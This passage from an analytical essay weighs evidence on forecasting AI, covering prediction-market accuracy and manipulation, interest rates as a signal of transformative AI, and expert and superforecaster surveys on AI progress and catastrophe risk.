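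*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Polymarket with Good Judgment's superforecasters on the same questions, which covered 25 interest rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.102 per meeting, against 0.126 for Polymarket (lower is better), and did better on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts. Karvetski, who wrote the paper, works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions. The daily forecasts all concern the same 25 decisions, so a few surprises could have produced much of the difference.

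In July 2026, Hypermind, another prediction market operator, reported that its accuracy was on par with that of Polymarket and Kalshi (Servan-Schreiber, 2026). All three companies concluded that their own forecasts were at least as good as their rivals'. Good Judgment's comparison deserves the most weight because both sides forecast the same decisions on the same days.

### Trading volume, big bets and insiders

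Trading volume, like a post's share count, is a doubtful sign of accuracy. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered 6,797 markets on subjects that could be useful to people other than gamblers. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but among shorter ones there was no significant relationship. The analyst runs FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasters, and so has an interest in finding shortcomings in prediction markets. But Clinton and Huang, after accounting for the type of question, also found that markets with more trading were no more accurate.

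High volume can come from very few people. In 2024, a French trader known as Théo held $42 million in bets on a Republican victory across four Polymarket accounts. At one point he owned more than 20% of the Yes shares on Trump. Trump won, but one result can't show whether the price was right. On Kalshi, Le found that political prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were much too close to 50 cents, with a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades. The same analysis on Polymarket was inconclusive. These results give no reason to assume that the biggest bettors know the most.

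Moving the price in a quiet market costs much less than $42 million. Bürgi and colleagues show the offers in a Kalshi market on US inflation six days before the April 2025 figures came out. Traders were offering $33.60 worth of Yes contracts at 32 cents and $3,336 worth at 33 cents. A buyer could have pushed the lowest asking price above 33 cents, at least briefly, by taking all of these offers for about $3,400. Television networks now show these prices, so a campaign or company might consider $3,400 cheap advertising.

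Other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, and Diercks and colleagues cite earlier research in which markets stayed reliable despite manipulation. This correction works well the week before an election but badly for the ten-year contract. A manipulator could raise that contract's price from 3 cents to 10, and skeptics would still earn more from a bond than from betting against the contract.

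Some trading volume may be fake. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for Polymarket accounts that traded mostly with a few others. They squared the share of an account's trading that went to each partner and added up the results, so an account with one partner scores 1 and one with two equal partners scores 0.5. About 18% of accounts scored 0.5 or more, but they made only 3.9% of purchases by value. Some of these accounts must be innocent, since anyone who has traded only once also scores 1, but the test would also miss a large ring that spreads its trades among many accounts.

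Insider trading makes prices more accurate, because someone who already knows the outcome moves the price toward the truth at other traders' expense. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 by betting on the downfall of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, which raised suspicions that the trader had inside knowledge. A sudden price jump may therefore be informative, but readers can't tell whether an insider, a manipulator or an excited gambler caused it until the event is over.

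Traders also disagreed in the same episode about whether the United States had "invaded" Venezuela. In such cases, the price partly reflects how traders expect the exchange to interpret a word. A reader who quotes the price as the probability of an invasion in the ordinary sense may be wrong even if the market is perfectly calibrated.

### Contracts about AI

AI is a very small part of prediction-market trading. Asterisk counts dozens of markets that track AI, with $25 million traded on which company will have the top model on a given date. That sum is equivalent to about 0.04% of all prediction-market trading in 2025.

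Kalshi's series "Best AIs this week?" pays out according to Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, so its prices are forecasts of popularity. An 80-cent price on a company's model would mean, at best, an 80% chance of winning that week's vote. It would provide no information about whether the model is safe, and little about whether it is the most capable. The price bears on AI risk only indirectly, as a clue to how close the race between companies is.

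Contracts on release dates would be easy to settle, but employees who know their company's plans could trade on them. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. A price that reflects inside knowledge could predict a launch date very well without giving any information about the product's dangers.

Laws also suit prediction markets, because anyone can look up whether a bill passed. In 2025, a Polymarket contract on trade policy, "US-China tariff agreement before 90-day deadline?", attracted about $500,000 in bets. The price stayed at around 60 to 80 cents for most of the summer, and the two countries reached an agreement shortly before the deadline. A similar contract on an AI law would help a company plan for regulation, but it would not help anyone judge whether the risk the law addresses is real.

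Contracts on AI incidents would bear more directly on risk, but Kalshi's experience with COVID-19 is discouraging. In 2021 it offered weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccination, which averaged only $8,000 in trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the contract "Germany COVID cases above 35K for week ending Dec. 28, 2021?" traded at 3 cents. It resolved as Yes. Events priced at 3 cents should happen occasionally, so one such miss proves little, but Asterisk reports several others. AI incidents would also be harder to count than infections, since the company involved may be the only one to know that an incident happened. The price of a contract on reported incidents would therefore depend partly on whether traders expect companies to disclose them.

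Wording matters most for contracts on artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system will meet a reader's own definition by the deadline. If one does, there is a 90% chance that the contract's judge will pay out. If none does, there is a 25% chance that the judge will pay out anyway, on the basis of a company's announcement or a benchmark result. The fair price is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 38 cents, nearly twice the 20% probability that the reader cares about.

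The closest result on accuracy comes from the 3,656 resolved markets in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Tech category, which isn't limited to AI. With each contract weighted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost about 21% (plausible range 6% to 36%), so a 5-cent contract was worth roughly 4 cents. With each dollar weighted equally, the loss was similar, but the range included zero.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids some of these problems. Its users stake no money, so they forgo no interest by answering questions about the distant future. The Asterisk article, written by Metaculus's former chief technology officer, describes the site's thousands of forecasts on global risks, health and technology as well calibrated. But too few of its questions matched those on Kalshi and Polymarket for a direct comparison of accuracy. Metaculus forecasters also lose no money for a careless answer, and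 they must wait as long for a score on a question about 2050 as traders would for a payout.

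## Interest rates as a market view of transformative AI

Long-dated contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi pay poorly, but someone eventually collects, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2040, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. The buyer of Yes would be dead if the bet won, while the buyer of No gets paid in every future in which they are alive to use the money. The fair price of Yes is therefore zero whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two, and any higher price reflects only locked-up capital or a taste for long shots.

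In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) describe a more general version of the problem. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on futures in which somebody still values money. The price of a prediction contract relative to a safe bond is one such ratio. But the bond's own price does depend on the chance of extinction, because a dollar promised for 2040 is worth less to someone who expects to be dead by then. A lower bond price means a higher interest rate, so interest rates might reveal a fear of extinction that prediction contracts can't.

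### The argument from saving

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this case in January 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They use the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. Their argument has five premises:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would either speed up economic growth enormously or kill everyone.
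2. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Bond prices reflect what is publicly known about AI, because investors can profit by correcting them.
5. Long-term real rates were low.

They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI any time soon. A standard formula puts numbers on the second and third premises:

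real rate = time preference + risk aversion × growth + yearly chance of extinction

Time preference is the return people want just for waiting. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. When risk aversion equals 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value they place on an extra dollar.

With a time preference of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. Adding a 2% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5%. If there is no extinction risk but growth rises to 30% a year, the rate is 31%.

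Chow and colleagues also built a model in which the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. In this model, the AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. The table shows how much each forecast would add to the 30-year real rate.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Predicted rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
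| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below the 2.8% that the model predicts with no prospect of transformative AI, so the model fits only roughly. Chow and colleagues rely on the rises it predicts instead of the level of rates. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and did not seem to give it particularly high odds within 30 to 50 years.

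### Past rates and growth

The test of the link between rates and growth used inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Payments on these bonds rise with inflation, so their yields measure the real rate directly. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the oldest data start in 1985, the periods overlap, and the four economies often boom and slump together, so the graphs contain far fewer independent cases than data points.

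Their follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds professional forecasts of growth. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample that used ordinary bond yields minus forecast inflation, the difference was only 0.19 points, and growth forecasts explained about 1% of the variation in rates.

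If those slopes held up to 30% growth, the real rate would rise by about 17 or 5 percentage points, depending on the slope, instead of the 28 the formula gives. Even a 5-point rise would be easy to notice. But no country in the data has grown nearly that fast, so the extrapolation is a guess.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the argument less carefully. It cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with the arrival of artificial general intelligence within 20 years. A one-year rate mainly reflects expectations about the coming year, so it could be the same even if everyone knew the technology would arrive in 2040. The paper also cites the 30-year rate, which is the relevant one.

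### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI. The first version of their paper covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates, from November 2022 to December 2025, on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

They followed US Treasury yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. They started early to allow for leaks, since outside testers sometimes get a model before the public does. Many of the periods overlap because sixteen of the releases fall in 2025, so they used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases near it. They then repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see what chance alone would produce.

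Yields fell around the releases. At some maturities the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point and lasted about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, changes this extreme occurred around random dates about 4% of the time when the analysis covered 15 days on either side, and 13% of the time when it covered 30.

The drops in yields were concentrated around the 17 releases where forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer. This is surprising because, according to the formula, news of faster progress should have raised yields. Around the other 13 releases, forecasters moved the date further away, and yields showed no clear change.

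Under a simple model with risk aversion of 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points, or did some of each. Over 30 releases, the totals are 1.47 points for growth or 2.93 points for the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these totals are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

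Yields since 2022 also cast doubt on whether the drops accumulate. Thirty lasting drops of a tenth of a percentage point would total three points, yet the 10-year real yield was higher in January 2026 than at the end of 2022. Either the drops faded or something else more than offset them.

The sample is also small, so events unrelated to AI could distort the result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond markets. The result remains statistically significant if any single date is removed, but not if certain sets of two or three are. In a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

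### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Several economists have proposed ways for yields to fall while investors become more optimistic about growth. Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone shares in the gains. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism, AI may shift wealth to owners of risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less.

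Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They argued first that asset prices weight investors by wealth, so the winners' wish to spend early would dominate, and second that 30% growth could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. Maresca's result shows that the first argument depends on who buys the bonds. Rich people also tend to save a larger share of their income, which would push rates down further.

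*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind.

They don't choose among the explanations, but they conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. This undermines the 2023 argument, because if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors have dismissed transformative AI.

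### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates are no longer low. The yield on 10-year inflation-linked government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. At auction, it was 1.94% in January 2026 (TreasuryDirect, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2026) and 2.17% in May (TreasuryDirect). It had reached 2.91% by December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and was 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

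The rise of about one point during 2026 does not by itself show that investors have begun to price in transformative AI, although it is close to what Chow and colleagues' model predicts for 30-year bonds if investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance within 20 years. When real rates rose by two points during 2022, Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

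Heavy government borrowing can also raise rates, both by using up savings and by making lenders worry about repayment. Companies that borrow to build data centers compete for the same savings, which pushes rates up even if the AI they run turns out to be ordinary. EconoTimes reports that the two-year Treasury yield, which depends heavily on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do soon, was 4.86%, not far below the 10-year yield of 5.07%. The yields alone don't show how much each of these causes contributes.

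### Whether anyone corrects the price

The fourth premise requires that some traders have thought about the question. In the comments on the forum post *AGI and the EMH*, a hedge fund trader wrote that "no one in rates markets talks about" AI causing a huge increase in growth. The trader added that these markets rarely account for events more than a year or two ahead, and that if rates did jump because of distant growth, the Federal Reserve would push them back down to protect the economy.

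Chow and colleagues replied that every profitable trade starts with something most people have missed. They also named investors who had noticed the prospect of transformative AI. Cathie Wood, a fund manager, expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank had raised $100 billion on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

The claim that rates traders ignore AI is weaker now than in 2023. PIMCO, a large bond manager, has published an analysis of whether AI will raise or lower interest rates, and it cites Andrews and Farboodi. Even so, a March 2026 podcast with Halperin covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates yet (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

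Traders also need a way to profit. Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond loses roughly 1% of its value for each year of its duration (a measure of how long its payments take to arrive). Privately held US government bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise would cut their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for slightly more than half of this sensitivity to interest rates. Anyone who had bet against those bonds would collect part of the loss.

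Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected in the comments that this incentive fails for extinction. A trader who foresees a pandemic gets paid when everyone else sees people falling ill, but if AI kills everyone suddenly, a trader who bet on doom dies before collecting. If the bet is wrong, the trader is embarrassed and loses their job. On this view, low rates show only that traders don't expect *other people* to become convinced of imminent doom within the next few years.

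The objection depends on how suddenly the danger arrives. Another commenter thought that faster growth, AI-assisted terrorism or wars would probably come first, so rates would rise while traders were still alive to profit. Chow and colleagues had acknowledged the problem of a sudden catastrophe in their post, and argued that refusing the bet requires both a belief in that scenario and strong skepticism about markets.

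They also pointed out that borrowing pays off even if market interest rates never rise to reflect the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in a year, and who can borrow $10 at a zero real rate, expects to repay only $5 on average. That person should keep borrowing until the rate reaches 100%, when they would owe $20 if they survived, or $10 on average.

Few people who expect extinction can act on that belief financially on a useful scale. Commenters noted that nobody offers large unsecured loans that come due in 15 years or more, and that a pension fund manager who expects the world to end can't realistically stop planning for payments after 2045. The case for reading interest rates as a forecast is therefore much stronger for a gradual economic boom than for sudden extinction.

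### When fear makes people save

The second premise is that people who expect to die early save less, and studies of individuals support it. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

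A danger that people might survive can lower real interest rates rather than raise them. People who fear losing their job to AI, or living through a war, have a reason to save. PIMCO expects this kind of precautionary saving to lower real rates over the medium term.

There is little evidence on how shared dangers affect saving. Chow and colleagues wrote in a forum post that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, but they reported in a later paper that such fear was associated with higher saving in American surveys. In both, they write that disasters short of extinction can lower interest rates.

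Uncertainty about growth can cancel out the effect of higher expected growth on interest rates. With risk aversion of 1, a fuller version of the formula subtracts half the variance of growth. Suppose AI raises expected growth from 2% to 4% but also raises its standard deviation to 20 percentage points. Half the variance is then 0.2² / 2 = 0.02, or 2%, so the real rate is 1% + 4% − 2% = 3%, the same as without AI. Andrews and Farboodi's model suggests that uncertainty explains very little of the drop in yields around releases, though that finding depends on the same strong assumptions as their growth estimates.

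Growth might also not reduce how much people value extra money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept in their paper that if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay as valuable as ever, and rates would not rise.

### The same rate for opposite futures

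Even if every premise were true, we could not tell from the real rate whether investors expected AI to go well. The formula gives a rate of 5% for 2% growth with a 2% yearly chance of extinction, and also for 4% growth with no chance of extinction. In Chow and colleagues' larger model, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. They don't claim that the rate reveals whether investors expect AI to go well, since they aim to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

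Comparing share prices with bond prices doesn't help measure extinction risk, because shares and bonds would both be worthless after extinction. Share prices are also an unreliable sign of an expected boom, because a boom could lower them by raising interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

Small risks are the hardest to detect. By the formula, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction adds 0.1 points to the real rate, and a 1% chance adds one point. If investors' estimate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the real rate would therefore rise by 0.9 points. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the yield, before subtracting inflation, varied by more than that over the previous 52 weeks, from 4.632% to 5.664%.

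## Forecasters with a track record: the existential risk tournament and the expert panel

A bond yield combines hopes and fears about AI in a single number, but researchers can also ask people directly how likely they think extinction is. Deciding whose answer to trust is hard, though expertise and a record of accurate forecasts both seem relevant. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has collected forecasts about AI from people with one or the other.

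### Fame and accuracy among pundits

Much of this work goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts most in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. He thought this was because people who see everything through one big idea make bold, simple predictions, which suit television but often turn out wrong.

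Reviewers of the book often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The finding about fame compares experts only with one another, so it doesn't show that famous experts forecast worse than ordinary people.

Most of the forecasts covered five years or less, but some were about whether countries would change their borders or acquire nuclear weapons over as long as 25 years. Researchers could not score the last of these until 2022. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they were no better at predicting border changes. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects, but both of these subjects change slowly and have a long history to study, unlike transformative AI.

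Tetlock and his collaborators later entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and called the most accurate 2% of their forecasters superforecasters. Superforecasters' skill on short-range questions is well established, and they outperformed Polymarket on central bank decisions in Good Judgment's comparison. It is less clear whether that skill extends to AI or the distant future.

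### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two numbers. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines from a few years away to 2100.

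Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the institute merged the teams so that each included both groups. In the fourth, each mixed team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final forecasts.

The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Neither reward works for a question about 2100, because nobody can wait for the answer, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. The hope is that someone who understands the arguments can predict what careful people will conclude. But a person who merely knows the prevailing opinion can also score well, and, as with surrogate scoring, people can be rewarded for a widely shared mistake.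 People who do well at this task also tend to forecast near events accurately, but it is unclear whether they forecast distant ones any better.

According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two estimates were still about eightfold apart after four months of debate, with rewards for persuading people. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the same people might give different estimates today.

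### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the third percentile.

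However, neither group did better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

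Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
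| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so together they may be little better than a single result as evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but only if the results were independent.

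The climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' advantage on AI, which is that people who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect more of it. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

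### Whether accurate forecasters worry more about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who forecast near-term events more accurately did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

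The sample is too small to rule out a weak relationship. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. Noise from scoring only 38 questions may also have hidden a relationship. The participants' limited range of forecasting skill may have done the same, since more than half were selected for their past accuracy.

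Overall records don't help a reader choose between 3% and 0.38%, because the two groups were equally accurate and the most accurate individuals didn't favor either answer. Even a strong correlation between short-range accuracy and risk estimates would have shown only which way the better forecasters leaned, not whether they were right about 2100. The experts' better results on AI are a reason to take them more seriously about how fast AI will improve, but they aren't direct evidence about how dangerous it will be.

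More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will help show whether people who forecast accurately three years ahead also do so eight years ahead, though 2100 will still be 70 years away.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The tournament recorded opinions at one moment, just before public interest in AI surged. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel's members as over 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public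 also take part. When the panel began, policy specialists were the largest expert group, with 119 people, and only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies.

The experts disagreed widely, but their professions explained little of the disagreement. The institute compared the four professions two at a time on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The panel's forecasts therefore don't support discounting economists as skeptics or company employees as enthusiasts.

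The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of forecasts. Superforecasters matched the experts on 69% and, where they differed, usually expected less. But in the 2026 surveys, superforecasters expected more progress than the experts on some questions.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, end of 2030 (asked in 2025) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
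| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 (asked in 2025) | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year by which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (asked in 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (asked in 2026) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

All of these groups expected much slower change than the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That May he said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. The tournament's participants did not beat trend extrapolation, which is a reason for some caution about both forecasts.

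### What the 23% figure meant

The panel's first report said the average expert thought there was a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely resemble a scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal explains that the survey had asked what *percentage of the panel* would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description, not how likely that scenario was.

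The two answers can differ greatly. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if it isn't. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, they should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute scores answers by squared error, so 36% should also earn the best score. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

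Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it. The 23% is therefore an average of answers from people who may have understood the question differently.

The institute corrected the wording in its report. Ezra Karger, its research director, defended the design, arguing that the panel's votes can be counted in 2030, whereas a forecast that progress will be "rapid" can't be scored objectively. Karger also noted that the report's main findings each had other support, and titotal agreed that the error, in one of 18 questions, didn't invalidate the rest. But titotal proposed first asking for the expert's own probability, then asking a second question that the institute can score.

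Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objects to the panel's "slow" scenario, in which household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Many people would consider that fast. Experts who expect less still have to choose "slow", so we can't tell from the panel's answers how many of them there are.

The headline forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is easy to misread in a similar way. Most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050, but that median assumes AGI arrives this century, to which the typical expert gave 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50%, or 40%, and the date by which it becomes more likely than not falls later in the 2050s or early 2060s. The forecasts are also for when most of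 the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, defined as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all economically useful desk work, at no more than five times the cost.

### How views changed in 2026

The same survey, taken in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is for developments such as agriculture, and level 10 is for developments such as the rise of humans.

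Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. People should respond this way if they learn that they have underestimated AI more than others have, but the survey doesn't show that this was the superforecasters' reason.

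One near-term forecast looked too low before the survey had even closed. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Experts predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts would be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

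### Forecasts of catastrophe

The next survey, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers risk itself. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for the two scenarios.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
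| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts overall put the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, an estimate it attributes to Amodei. The gap is wider than it looks, because such a disaster should be more likely than extinction.

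The overall figures also allow a rough estimate of the probability the experts gave to rapid progress, which the misread question failed to measure. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an overall risk of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The figures for 2030 imply about 24%. The experts' real estimate is probably lower because the panel also considered a moderate scenario, and the calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different answers.

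Because the risk estimates depend on how fast AI improves, the accuracy of past near-term forecasts has some bearing on long-term risk. If the two scenarios are the only possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 4%, and someone who gives it a 75% chance should put it at 8%. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to lean toward the higher figure. But the 2% and 10% used in this calculation are guesses that nobody has been able to check.

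Forecasts of smaller disasters would test skill at predicting harm more directly than forecasts of benchmarks do. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, and people can score that forecast when the date arrives. Several such questions could begin to separate good judges of AI danger from poor ones.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. In September 2026, the institute launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. The models' record on ordinary questions is no better a guide to the accuracy of those forecasts than a superforecaster's record would be.

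### Two Millennium Prize problems in eleven weeks

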